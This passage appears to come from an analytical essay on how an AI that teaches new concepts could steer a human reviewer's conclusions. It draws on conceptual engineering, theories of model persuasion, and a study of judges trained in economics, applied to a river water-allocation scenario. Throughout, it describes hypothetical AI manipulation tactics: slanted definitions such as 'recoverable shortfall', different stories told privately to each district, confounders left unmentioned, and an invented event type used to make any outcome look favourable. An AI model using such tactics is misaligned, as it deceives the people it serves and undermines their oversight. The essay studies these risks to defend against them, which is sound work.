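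"Recoverable shortfall" could work the same way. The AI's definition is the entry rule. The exit rule, which the AI need not state, might be that a recoverable shortfall calls for no compensation. Together, the two rules let the reviewer infer "nobody is owed anything" from "the water arrives within twelve months". If the AI had stated that inference to her directly, she would probably have asked about the crops.

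Dummett was suspicious of any new word that lets people draw conclusions, stated in their old words, that they couldn't draw before. Robert Brandom objected in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that this would count against much of science, since a concept like temperature is valuable because of the new conclusions it permits. Brandom instead judges a concept by whether the step from the conditions for applying it to the conclusions drawn from it is a good one. Thomasson's example of "fish" supports him. The word once covered sea creatures in general, but biologists now require a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills, so they can infer how a fish breathes and reproduces. The reviewer can therefore test a new term by writing down when it applies and what she is supposed to conclude from it, then trying to defend that step without using the term.

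### Whether the judgement can be taken out

This test works only if the reviewer can separate the description from the evaluation, and philosophers disagree about whether people can. R. M. Hare thought a thick concept combines a description with an attitude. If so, she could keep the description "made up within twelve months" and drop the approval.

John McDowell, in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), doubted that every thick concept can be separated into a description and an evaluation. An outsider who didn't see the point of a community's concept of courage might be unable to predict which new acts its members would call courageous. The acts might have nothing in common except that they deserve admiration. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in *From Thick to Thin* (2009) that such a concept can still have two parts. Someone who calls a distribution "just" may mean that it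 is good because of some unspecified feature of how it divides things. An outsider would then have to make value judgements to predict how people use the word, even though its meaning contains only a partial description and the thin concept "good".

Pekka Väyrynen goes further in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013). He argues that the evaluation usually isn't part of the word's meaning, and that listeners infer it from how people normally talk. The evaluation remains when speakers use the word in a question or a denial. People who see nothing wrong with sexual display are reluctant to say either that a show was lewd or that it wasn't. When Oscar Wilde was asked in court whether a story was blasphemous, he replied that the word was not one of his.

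Whether the river reviewer can use "recoverable shortfall" without accepting its reassurance depends largely on how she learned the term. It has a definition, which she can keep while rejecting the reassurance. But the AI could instead teach by example, as the chess researchers did with AlphaZero's moves, by showing her forty past shortages sorted into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. If the sorting reflected the AI's own view of which shortages matter, she would have learned the kind of concept McDowell had in mind, with no separate description to keep if she rejected that view.

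Definitions don't always keep everyday associations out either. In *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, Kitsik cites Edouard Machery's argument that biologists believe they are using "innate" as a technical concept but still tend to assume that an innate trait is typical of a species, hard to change and useful. Machery would have biology give up the word. Similarly, a reviewer who has memorised the twelve-month definition may go on thinking of "recoverable" losses as minor.

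Philosophers disagree about whether to build a judgement into the concept of a "conspiracy theory". Giulia Napolitano and Kevin Reuter want to define the term so that every conspiracy theory is defective as a claim to knowledge, which they say fits ordinary usage. Others want a neutral definition, because some conspiracies are real and each theory should be judged on its evidence. Shields (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Conceptual Domination, and the Case of Conspiracy Theories*, opposes the negative definition, arguing that powerful people use the label to dismiss awkward questions, even from people who haven't alleged a conspiracy. The two definitions might cover many of the same theories, but a reader with the negative one has a reason to reject a new theory before looking into it.

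### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Conceptual engineers try to improve concepts, and Cappelen and Plunkett give Sally Haslanger's work on gender and race as a standard example. In *Gender and Race* (2000), Haslanger begins by asking what people need these concepts for. She calls this approach "ameliorative" because its aim is to find the concept that would serve people best, whatever they currently mean by the word. Her purpose is to fight injustice, so she proposes defining women, roughly, as people whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features linked to a female role in reproduction.

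On this definition, a woman whom nobody subordinated would not count as a woman. Katharine Jenkins has argued that the concept should include gender identity, and Haslanger later accepted that her definition wrongly excluded women whom others prevent from presenting as women. Under Haslanger's method, a concept is legitimate if it serves purposes that hold up under critical examination, which allows for such corrections.

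In the river case, the districts may want a concept of shortage they can use to decide whom to compensate, while the AI may need a quantity it can minimise over a whole year. Both purposes are reasonable, but they lead to different definitions.

Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett introduced the term "conceptual ethics" in 2013 for the study of which concepts people should use and why. Doing conceptual ethics doesn't require changing how others speak. A reviewer does it when she asks whether "recoverable" is a sensible category for deciding compensation, even if she knows little about rivers.

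### Who controls what a word means

Herman Cappelen doubts that conceptual engineers can deliberately change what words mean. In *Fixing Language* (2018), he assumes an externalist theory, on which a word's meaning depends partly on facts outside any speaker's head, such as how people introduced the word and passed it on. He argues that nobody knows enough of these facts to predict or direct a change in meaning, although he thinks people should keep trying. If he is right, the AI couldn't change what "fair" means in English just by using it to mean "adequate".

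Several philosophers have replied that people have more control than this. Steffen Koch thinks communities influence meaning slowly and collectively, as they do the climate. Mark Pinder argues that engineers need only change what speakers mean when they use a word, which can differ from its meaning in the language. Thomasson treats meanings as social norms for using words, and people sometimes change social norms on purpose.

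Cappelen's doubt has much less force when a teacher gives one small group a new technical term. The districts had no history of using "recoverable shortfall" before the AI introduced it, and the reviewer relies on the AI as the expert. On an externalist theory, these facts could make the AI's definition correct even if the reviewer misunderstands it. The AI would have less control over her inferences than over the definition, because the everyday sense of "recoverable" might mislead her in ways the AI hadn't intended.

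Small groups seem to agree on concepts easily in some settings. In *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem*, Gibbons cites experiments in which people working through a maze together soon settled on shared ways of describing it. But they had a common goal and nothing to gain by refusing to agree. The three districts compete for the same water, so their board may argue over a term that a single reviewer would have learned without dispute.

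### Definitions that serve other ends

Philosophers who study disputes over words often assume that both sides want to find the best concept. *Conceptual Domination* (Shields, 2021) calls this the "Inquiry Assumption" and argues that it is often false. One of its examples is a 2002 US Justice Department memo, which counted physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. Under this definition, interrogators could waterboard prisoners without torturing them. The legal scholar David Luban told Congress that the memo didn't cite an obvious precedent, in which a court had upheld the convictions of law officers for waterboarding prisoners. Luban concluded that its writers had worked backwards from the answer they wanted.

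Shields calls this "conceptual domination", which means using an institution's authority to make others accept a view of a concept because it serves interests that are unrelated to inquiry or hinder it. In another example, a 2017 bill in the US Congress claimed to outlaw pyramid schemes, which pay members mainly for recruiting more members. Lobbyists for companies that sell through networks of distributors helped to draft it. The bill defined a pyramid scheme as one that paid people for recruitment rather than for sales to "ultimate users", but it counted the distributors themselves as ultimate users. A company could therefore escape the definition without selling anything to an outsider. The AI could do something similar by adding a note that "later deliveries" means deliveries to any of the three districts. A shortage in one district would then count as recoverable if the other two got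 extra water.

Shields suggests four signs of domination, none of them conclusive: the speakers reason unusually badly, use their authority to settle the dispute, refuse to defend their definition to people with relevant expertise, and hide the interests behind it. These signs concern conduct, and people can dominate others in this sense without intending to, so an observer could look for most of them in an AI without first deciding whether it has motives.

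On this account, excluding people from a decision about a concept isn't always wrong. Cell biologists can decide among themselves how to understand cell death, but voters are entitled to a say in a referendum on what counts as marriage. Giving people a concept is legitimate, then, if everyone entitled to a say gets one and the arguments can change the outcome. In the river case, hydrologists might reasonably decide how to measure a shortage, while the districts should decide which shortages are acceptable. "Recoverable shortfall" combines the two questions, so an expert who defines the term could make a decision that belongs to the districts.

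Shields's account doesn't cover every slanted vocabulary. An honest AI that teaches the concepts it planned with and answers every objection might show none of the four signs.

### Concepts taught for the learner's own good

The AI might also choose its terms to help her. Perhaps it has noticed that reviewers panic over brief shortages, and uses the word "recoverable" to calm them. Kitsik calls this kind of influence "paternalistic cognitive engineering". It means deliberately shaping how people form beliefs to improve their understanding, based on assumptions about how their minds work and without consulting them. Courts do something similar when they keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors who would give them too much weight.

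Kitsik objects that people could reasonably see this as violating their right to govern their own minds, especially when the teacher could have argued with them openly. A doctor who steers a patient towards an operation by saying that 99 percent of patients survive it could instead have recommended it and given reasons. The patient may resent the steering even if the advice was good. On this view, the AI acts legitimately if it offers the term as a proposal, explains how the term is meant to affect her thinking, and lets her refuse.

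Some would defend changing a learner's concepts without consulting her on the grounds that chance or less friendly people will shape them anyway. Kitsik answers that a teacher can instead make her aware of how concepts influence her and then suggest a better one. Benefits to other people can sometimes justify not consulting her, but only when the case for those benefits is specific. A general claim that knowledge tends to help society isn't enough, since it would also permit playing physics lectures to a sleeping neighbour.

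Consultation is limited because the reviewer can't fully judge a concept before she learns it, and afterwards she may judge it partly by standards she learned with it. The AI could reduce this problem by describing, in words she already knows, a case where the new term would change her mind. For example, it could tell her that she would stop counting the July shortage as a loss.

### Why concept change should stay difficult

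Queloz and Bieber (2021), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, think liberal democracies should be glad that people are slow to adopt better concepts, though most conceptual engineers regret it. Their liberal argument follows the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that societies should limit any power they would fear in the wrong hands. The power to change everyone's concepts could do great good, but whoever held it next might abuse it, and people who already benefit from oppressive concepts would be well placed to take control of it.

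In their democratic argument, a government needs the consent of the people it governs, and that consent depends on the people's concept of legitimacy. If the government could choose that concept, it could define legitimacy by criteria it already met. Anyone who used the concept competently would then have to conclude that the government was legitimate, but their consent would no longer restrain it.

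The example shows that a concept can determine a conclusion, but a further assumption is needed to determine a verdict. A citizen could agree that the government is "legitimate" in the official sense and still call it unjust. The power that Queloz and Bieber fear would also have to shape her other concepts or discourage her from using them. The AI's lessons alone don't give it that power, though a board that accepted only the AI's terms might give it some.

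Queloz and Bieber allow an exception for professions that need a common vocabulary. Doctors must mean the same thing by the name of a disease, so the World Health Organization publishes a standard classification and revises it regularly. Queloz and Bieber set three conditions for this kind of control: it should cover a limited domain, people should introduce new concepts openly, and those in charge should be accountable, for example to members who can vote them out. Schools are a harder case because teachers give children concepts under some compulsion. Liberal societies accept this for arithmetic because children should later be able to examine what they learned.

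By these standards, an association of water engineers could legitimately define "shortfall" for every river scheme in the country. An AI that defines the term for its own plan can limit where the definition applies and be open about what it is doing, but it is harder to hold accountable. The districts could dismiss the AI if they disliked its definitions, but they might not be able to once they had given it control of the valves.

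In his later book, *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), Queloz asks what gives a concept authority over people's thinking. He argues that people have reason to use a concept if they need it, given their concerns, abilities and circumstances. They may need a vague concept rather than a precise and consistent one. This helps explain why the AI's definition isn't better than "went short" just because it is more precise. The farmers need a concept that reflects when the water arrives, which a twelve-month total doesn't. On Queloz's account, the AI would have to show that the districts need its term.

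### "Hallucination" and "Super Intelligence"

AI developers have already given the public many terms with both a technical and an everyday meaning. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) discuss terms such as "hallucination", "reasoning", "alignment" and "agent". "Alignment" suggests harmony with human values, but technically it often means doing well on a narrow substitute, such as a model of which answers people prefer. LaCroix et al. coin "glosslighting" for using a familiar term to evoke its everyday meaning while being able to retreat to the technical one when challenged. They hold researchers responsible for misunderstandings they could have foreseen, whatever they intended, and don't think a footnote or quotation marks are enough.

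Their argument rests on examples of varying strength, and they don't measure how far each term misleads people. "Reasoning" looks less misleading now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because more of what people would infer from the word has turned out to be true. "Hallucination" is a better example, since a model that invents a citation isn't misperceiving anything. On this view, legitimate teaching requires terms whose everyday associations won't foreseeably mislead the learner.

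LaCroix and colleagues revive a suggestion from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In the 1970s, he complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" before showing that the parts deserved them. He advised programmers to use a label such as "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that the part did what they claimed. The districts could likewise ask the AI to write "type 4 shortage" until they had decided what should follow from such a shortage.

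The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. A clause quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) also points out that the definition hasn't changed. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so a program that recommends films would seem to qualify. The order kept the term's entry rule but invited people to draw new conclusions.

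The order's stated reason is that the new term better conveys the technology's promise and growing abilities. According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the change was meant to improve public attitudes. The article cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that President Trump has said "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

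The government chose the word by authority, which is one of Shields's signs of domination, but it announced the change and gave its reasons. The change also largely meets Queloz and Bieber's conditions, since the order binds only the executive branch and voters can replace a president. It does worse by the standard of LaCroix and colleagues, because AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a mostly hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. A reader who sees that an agency uses "SI" to sort applications could easily misunderstand.

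The order hasn't fully worked even within the government. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some federal agencies were still saying "AI" more than two months later, although Trump had called people who didn't use the new term "the enemy". This fits Cappelen's view that common words are hard to change on command. But the agencies had used the term "AI" for years, and the river reviewer has no such older name for a recoverable shortfall.

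### When to refuse a word

Gibbons points out that resisting a new concept is often rational, because people stand to gain or lose from its effects. Meat producers benefited when Mississippi stopped makers of plant-based food from calling their products burgers, and the makers had good reason to fight the rule. People may also resist for moral reasons, as opponents of waterboarding did over the meaning of "torture", or for show. Someone who insists that Scandinavian countries aren't "really" socialist may care more about impressing political allies than about the concept.

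This account explains when people will resist, but it doesn't show that the winning side is right. Gibbons advises conceptual engineers to change what people gain from conflict instead of relying on argument alone. In the river case, the two districts that would get enough water have little reason to object to "recoverable shortfall", while the third has strong reason to. If the plan had to compensate farmers for crops lost while they waited, the third district could accept the term at much less risk. The AI would also have to count those losses as a cost.

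## Persuasion by supplying an interpretation of known facts

A persuader can sometimes change people's minds without adding, hiding or rewording any facts. For example, buyers may already know about an area's schools and high house prices when an estate agent tells them that the schools explain the prices. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) call this "model persuasion" in *Using Models to Persuade*. A model here is a way of interpreting data that gives the probability of the data under each possible state of the world. Their theory gives exact limits on how far a persuader can shift the beliefs of someone who already knows the facts.

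### Fit and change of belief

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to know how likely the sixth is to succeed, and initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If one rate governs all the companies, Bayes's rule gives an estimate of (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57 percent. A persuader then tells her that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If she accepts this, her estimate rises to (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent.

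She accepts the persuader's interpretation because it makes the record less surprising. With a single success rate, the probability of exactly this sequence is 1/60, or 1.7 percent. With a new rate after the second company, it is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3 percent. She would accept this interpretation even if the rate had never changed.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam call this probability the "fit" of a model. Let h be the record, μ₀(ω) the receiver's initial probability for a state ω, and π(h | ω) the probability that the model gives the record in that state. Then, adding over all states,

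Fit = Σ π(h | ω) μ₀(ω).

The receiver adopts the persuader's model if it fits at least as well as her own. Bayes's rule then gives her new belief in each state:

μ(ω) = π(h | ω) μ₀(ω) / Fit.

Since π(h | ω) can't exceed 1, μ(ω) can't exceed μ₀(ω)/Fit. The better a model fits, the less it can raise any belief, because data that fit well are unsurprising and give people little reason to change their minds. For example, a persuader who wants to raise a belief from 20 to 50 percent needs a model with a fit of at most 0.2/0.5, or 40 percent.

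Another of their examples shows the trade-off. Pat thinks 20 percent of actively managed funds are good, and will buy one only if he thinks it is at least 50 percent likely to be good. The fund on offer had high returns last year.

| Reading of last year's returns | Chance of high returns, good fund | Chance of high returns, bad fund | Fit | Pat's belief that the fund is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
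| Pat's own | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| High returns prove that a fund is good | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| All good funds and a few bad ones do well | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
| Every fund did well last year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Pat rejects the claim that high returns prove a fund is good, because it would make the returns he saw a rare event, and his own reading explains them better. The broker succeeds with the more modest claim that a few bad funds also do well. If Pat thought only 10 percent of funds were good, his own reading would have a fit of 30 percent. No model he would accept could raise his belief that the fund was good above 0.1/0.3, or 33 percent, so the broker couldn't persuade him.

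A longer record doesn't necessarily protect the receiver. Any honest interpretation gives a low probability to a long, irregular series of events, so a false one can fit better. Even with five companies, an investor willing to consider any interpretation could end up 99 percent confident in the sixth. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that a persuader will fail if there is enough data with only one possible interpretation, but will benefit from enough ambiguous data. Twenty years of noisy river records could therefore make the reviewer easier to mislead.

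### Competing persuaders and private messages

Suppose a rival who sells index funds tells Pat that every fund did well last year. This reading has a fit of 100 percent, so the broker can't offer one that fits better, and Pat goes back to his initial 20 percent. But if Pat's own reading was correct, he should have been at 43 percent, and the rival has protected him from the broker's exaggeration by persuading him to ignore useful evidence.

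When two persuaders want opposite things and the receiver will consider any interpretation of the data, the only stable outcome is generally that the data don't change her mind. If one persuader proposes an interpretation that changes her view, the other can propose one that fits the data better and changes it less.

Honest advisers are at a disadvantage in such contests because the true interpretation often involves a lot of luck and so fits the facts poorly. In the example of the entrepreneur, an adviser could keep the investor's estimate at the correct 57 percent by telling a false story that fits the record 29 times better than the truth. An optimistic persuader could then raise her estimate to only 76 percent, compared with 99 percent if the adviser had told the truth.

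Persuaders also do better when they can speak to people separately. Oscar thinks that 40 percent of funds are good, and that good and bad funds alike have a 64 percent chance of high returns. The broker can persuade him by saying that all good funds and 40 percent of bad ones have high returns. This story fits the facts exactly as well as Oscar's own interpretation, and it raises his estimate that the fund is good to 62.5 percent. Pat would accept this story too, but it would lower his estimate from 43 to 38 percent. Any story strong enough to persuade Pat would fit the facts too poorly for Oscar to accept. In private, the broker can tell each of them a different story and sell to both. An AI that briefed the three districts separately would have the same advantage over one that had to address them together.

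The theory assumes that receivers compare only the interpretations they have heard or already hold, and that they don't ask who benefits from an interpretation or whether somebody composed it after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that their main results still hold when receivers are somewhat more sceptical, but only experiments can show whether real people choose the interpretation that best fits the data.

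### Advisers, investors and ten years of results

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested the theory on pairs of online participants, each made up of an adviser and an investor. Both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that its chief executive had changed once and that each executive had a fixed chance of success per year. The investor had to estimate the current executive's chance of success and was more likely to win a bonus if the estimate was accurate.

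The adviser sent the investor a story consisting of the year of the change, the old success rate and the current one. A third of advisers did better if the investor's estimate was high, a third if it was low, and a third if it was accurate. Investors knew the three possible incentives but not which one their adviser had.

Only the current rate affected anyone's pay, but an adviser could choose the old rate and the year of the change to make a false claim fit the record. Suppose the true success rate fell from 66 to 50 percent after the sixth year. An adviser who wants a high estimate might say that it rose from 33 to 72 percent after the third. The earlier date credits the current executive with some of the predecessor's successes. On average, advisers with something to gain shifted the current rate they reported in their own favour and the old rate in the opposite direction.

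Investors' estimates moved the way the advisers wanted, even when the advisers had no more information than the investors and both sides knew it. The investors therefore can't simply have been deferring to inside knowledge.

In another part of the experiment, 180 investors chose between a human adviser's story and a computer's without knowing which was which. In the first round, the computer's story was true, and investors chose the human's story 49 percent of the time. Because this is close to chance, and a third of the advisers had an incentive to be accurate, the result shows that investors couldn't recognise the truth, but not that they preferred a false story.

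In later rounds, the computer kept its claim about the current executive but supported it with either well-fitting or random numbers. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the computer's story fitted well. Fit therefore matters, but investors chose much less consistently than the theory assumes.

The advisers saw the computer's story before writing their own. When the computer's story fitted well, they made theirs fit better too, and those who wanted a high or low estimate exaggerated less. Exaggeration fell by only about five points on a hundred-point scale between the worst and best possible fit of the computer's story, and the statistical evidence for this drop was fairly weak.

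Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, each with 90 of them:

- they told investors what their adviser stood to gain;
- they asked investors to write down their own reading of the record before hearing the adviser's;
- they hid the record from the adviser, who then couldn't fit a story to it.

Without these measures, investors with a biased adviser were off by about 15 points on average. Each measure changed this by less than one point.

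Disclosing the advisers' incentives made investors more sceptical. But about 30 percent of the stories from biased advisers were true, and investors couldn't easily tell which. They did better when the adviser lied and apparently worse when the adviser told the truth. A warning that the AI has a stake in the river plan could have the same effect, since the reviewer still wouldn't know which of the AI's readings to doubt. Writing down her own reading first might help her more than it helped these investors, who had only ten results to go on and no special knowledge of the company.

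### Stories prepared in advance

Schwartzstein and Sunderam's persuader sees the data before choosing a story. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) considers a persuader who has to speak before the data arrive but can offer several stories. Before an election, for example, a politician might tell voters that the system is fair while also spreading a theory that it is rigged. Voters who expect him to win believe the first story if officials declare him the winner and the second if they don't. Either result makes them more confident that he is the rightful president. He couldn't achieve this with a single story, because if one result made voters more confident, the other would have to make them less confident.

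Suppose the river reviewer thinks it 60 percent likely that the AI's valve system is sound. Before a trial season, the AI tells her that sound systems run smoothly and unsound ones run roughly. Another source tells her that sound systems run roughly while they adjust to a river, and that unsound ones run smoothly because they never adjust. She believes whichever account makes the season she observes more likely. A smooth season has a probability of 60 percent under the AI's account and 40 percent under the other, so after a smooth season she believes the AI and concludes that the system is sound. For a rough season the probabilities are reversed, so she believes the other source and still concludes that the system is sound.

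Aina shows that the receiver's initial belief limits how far this method can move her. By Aina's theorem, if the reviewer began at 40 percent, prepared stories could raise her belief to 80 percent whatever happened, but no further. She would probably notice the contradiction if one adviser told her both stories, but Aina points out that contradictions may be less obvious when different people spread them.

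The reviewer could insist on one coherent story before the season starts. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) proves that a similar requirement always restricts the persuader, but finds that it sometimes also harms the receiver. In Ispano's model, the receiver knows how often each test result occurs but not what it means. Suppose a plan has a 30 percent chance of being good, the receiver approves any plan that seems at least 50 percent likely to be good, and a test is right 75 percent of the time. The test will then come out negative 60 percent of the time.

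A persuader who wants approval as often as possible, but can make only one of the two results look favourable, picks the negative result because it is more common. The learner, who is told that a negative result is a good sign, approves after negative results, rejects after positive ones, and makes the right decision 25 percent of the time. If the persuader could reinterpret each result as it arrived, the learner would approve everything and be right 30 percent of the time. With the correct interpretation, she would be right 75 percent of the time.

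Ispano accepts that a receiver who knows which result is better might reject such a story. The danger is greater with unfamiliar measures, such as an index the AI has just taught her. In most of the cases Ispano considers, the requirement does no harm and sometimes helps, so asking for it is still sensible.

### Choosing which causes to mention

In *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), the persuader chooses which variables the receiver hears about and the causal story that connects them. The receiver sees complete and accurate data on every variable the persuader mentions. A naive receiver accepts any causal story consistent with the data, so a correlation is enough to convince her that one variable causes another. A sophisticated receiver accepts that one variable causes another only if the data rule out every other causal story about the variables she has heard of.

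The main example is a business school that wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises earnings. Suppose an MBA has no such effect, and people with MBAs earn more only because ability and social skills lead to both the degree and higher earnings. A sophisticated employee will at first suspect that high earners choose to take MBAs. The school then mentions a third variable, work experience, which raises earnings but is unrelated to having an MBA. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, experienced people would be more likely to have one, but they aren't. Among people with the same earnings, however, experience and MBAs are related, since those who earn a lot with little experience are more likely to have the degree. The only causal explanation using these three variables that fits the data is that experience and the MBA both raise earnings, so the employee reasons correctly from true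 data to a false conclusion.

Correcting this mistake is harder for an employer, who has to mention every common cause of MBAs and earnings, and there may be many. Mentioning ability alone isn't enough, because earnings and MBAs remain correlated among equally able people. A sophisticated employee has some protection, since nobody can persuade them that an effect causes its own cause.

However, Burkovskaya and Starkov's sophisticated receiver never suspects a common cause that nobody has mentioned, though a trained researcher would look for one early on. Their result applies best to people who check rival explanations using only the variables they have been given. The AI could show the river reviewer that districts with automatic valves waste less water, and discuss rainfall at length, without mentioning that richer districts bought the valves and also repaired their pipes.

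### Who chose the terms in the data

In all these models, the receiver already understands the terms used to describe the data. Barron and Fries's investors saw a green or red dot for each year, and nobody asked what made a year a success. The receiver's goals also stay fixed, so Pat wants a good fund throughout. A teacher of concepts can influence what counts as success and how much the learner cares about it.

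Suppose the river system has run for five trial seasons. Total deliveries met total demand in all five, but one district went short in the first two. In the reviewer's old terms, the record is two failures followed by three successes. This is the same as the entrepreneur's record, so the next season has a 57 percent chance of success, or 80 percent if the AI persuades her to ignore the first two seasons. In the AI's terms, all five seasons were "adequate". The simplest reading, with one success rate throughout, then gives the next season a (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86 percent, chance of success.

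The probability of five adequate seasons on this reading is 1/6, or 17 percent, twice the fit of the story that ignores the first two seasons. The AI seems to have improved the fit while raising her estimate. The trade-off prevents this only for rival readings of the same record, and here the record has changed. Comparing fit across the two descriptions would be a mistake, because a vaguer description covers more possible seasons and so is always at least as probable. Fit can help her choose between explanations of why seasons were adequate, but not between counting adequate seasons and counting seasons in which no district went short.

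The theory also assumes that the receiver has initial beliefs the persuader can't replace. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader who could supply those beliefs along with the interpretation could make a sufficiently open-minded receiver believe anything. A reviewer who has just learned the term "recoverable shortfall" may well rely on the AI for her first estimate of how common such shortfalls are.

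Aina's limits similarly disappear if the persuader can add one kind of event that never happens but that the receiver thinks is possible. The AI might teach the reviewer the term "cascade season" and tell her that unsound valve systems produce them. If no river has ever had one, every season she observes, smooth or rough, will look like evidence that the system is sound. Her best defence would be to ask for records of a cascade season on another river.

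## What happened to judges who were taught economics

Between 1976 and 1998, almost half of US federal judges took an intensive course in economics. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) compared the judges' rulings before and after the course. This allowed them to study experts who spend weeks learning a vocabulary and then use it in decisions that bind other people. The earlier studies had lower stakes or less teaching. The framing experiments tested single metaphors, which had only small effects, and the investors who heard false stories about a company risked only a bonus.

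### Two weeks of economics

The legal scholar Henry Manne started the course, and corporations and pro-business foundations paid for much of it. Judges stayed free at a beachside hotel with their families, but in the early years classes began at nine in the morning and sometimes ended after ten at night. Milton Friedman, Paul Samuelson and other leading economists lectured on property rights, contracts, regulation, monopoly and basic statistics.

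Supporters of law and economics, the movement behind the course, judge legal rules largely by whether they are economically efficient. They consider a company negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm multiplied by the chance of that harm. If a barrier would remove a 1 percent chance of a $100,000 injury, the company should pay up to $1,000 for it, but isn't negligent if it refuses to pay $2,000. They think about punishment in a similar way. If offenders gain $1,000 and face a one-in-ten chance of punishment, only a penalty worth more than $10,000 will deter them. On this view, the penalty should depend on how many offenders escape, which a judge who thinks of punishment as retribution has no reason to consider.

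In a 2024 draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu quote the lecturer Armen Alchian, who wanted "to show you that what you thought was bad really may not be". But Henry Butler, a later director, told judges that if they were doing their job properly, the course shouldn't change the results of many cases.

### Comparing judges with themselves

Judges who later took the course already used more economics language than their colleagues, so comparing attenders with judges who never attended would be misleading. Ash and colleagues therefore left out the judges who never attended. They measured how each attender's decisions changed after the course, then subtracted the change over the same years among judges on the same court who attended at another time. Suppose one judge took the course in 1980 and a colleague took it in 1986. If the first judge's share of votes against government agencies rose from 70 to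 85 percent around 1980, while the colleague's rose from 70 to 73 percent, the estimated effect is 15 − 3 = 12 percentage points.

This method works only if the timing of attendance was more or less accidental. The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places, so late applicants waited for a later session. Courts also assign judges to most cases at random, and judges who attended didn't hear more economics cases after the course than before.

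The comparison can't show how judges who never took the course would have reacted to it. It also shows little about long-run effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course.

### What changed after the course

The researchers studied about 200,000 decisions by federal appeals courts from 1970 to 2005, and about a million criminal sentences by the trial courts below them from 1992 to 2003. To measure economics language, they started with a list of terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". Judges seldom use these exact words, so the researchers used a program that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. They then scored each opinion by how close its words were to those on the list.

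| Outcome | Change within five or six years | Change over all years |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 points | +17 points |
| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases | +30 points | +5 points (not significant) |
| Conservative votes in all other cases | +6 points (not significant) | +3 points (not significant) |
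| Prison sentences, all crimes | +6 points | +5 points |
| Prison sentences, non-drug crimes | +8 points | +6 points |
| Prison sentences, drug crimes | +5 points (not significant) | +5 points (marginally significant) |

The change in language was larger before 1987, when economics was still new to most judges, at about half a standard deviation. The 30-point rise in conservative votes is based on only 800 votes, so the 16-point rise in votes against agencies is better evidence, though its margin of error runs from about 3 to 29 points. In the appendix, the average rate of voting against these agencies is 87 percent, and adding 16 points would take it above 100. Either the judges behind the estimate started well below the average, or the estimate is too high.

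The study provides little evidence that trained judges treated drug crimes differently. The 5-point effect for drug crimes isn't reliably different from the 8-point effect, and over all years the two effects were almost the same. Ash and colleagues nevertheless attribute the weaker result for drug crimes to the lecturers, because Friedman always began with the case for legalising recreational drugs.

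The researchers also counted statistical terms such as "median" and "standard error". Judges didn't use these more often after the course, and may have used them less, although the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses". The judges seem to have learned the concepts of cost and deterrence without learning how to check the size of a cost or a deterrent effect. This may be because most sessions were about theory. A river reviewer who learned to talk about "adequate" seasons without learning to check the totals would have the same gap.

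Over the full period, the effect on language almost vanished while the effect on votes stayed at 17 points. If that is right, a teacher's influence on judges' verdicts can outlast the influence on their vocabulary, and a search of later opinions for economic terms would miss it. However, other judges were also learning economics, from law schools and elsewhere, so the trained judges may have kept their new words while other judges adopted them too. A second measure, how closely an opinion resembled those in economics cases, was still 0.11 standard deviations higher over the full period.

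### How much depends on the method

Judges who attended the course had already begun to vote against agencies more often in the three years before it. Some may have signed up because their views were changing, in which case the estimated effect of the course includes a change that was already under way. This early trend disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, and the effect of the course remains. Ash and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule the problem out.

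A bigger worry is that the results depend on how cases are weighted. The researchers gave each judge equal weight in each year, however many cases the judge decided. When they weighted every case equally instead, the effect on votes against agencies fell from 16 points to −1, and the effect on language fell to 0.1 standard deviations, which wasn't significant. They reply that the course changed language most in the early years, when courts had fewer cases. Capping the most extreme weights also leaves an effect on votes of 12 points, though only a marginally significant one. Even so, it is hard to rely on a voting effect that disappears when busy courts count for more.

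The sentencing result is firmer. The estimate is about 7 points without weights, and about 4 when the comparison includes judges who never attended the course. The only serious doubt is that a strict statistical test couldn't rule out an uneven trend before the course.

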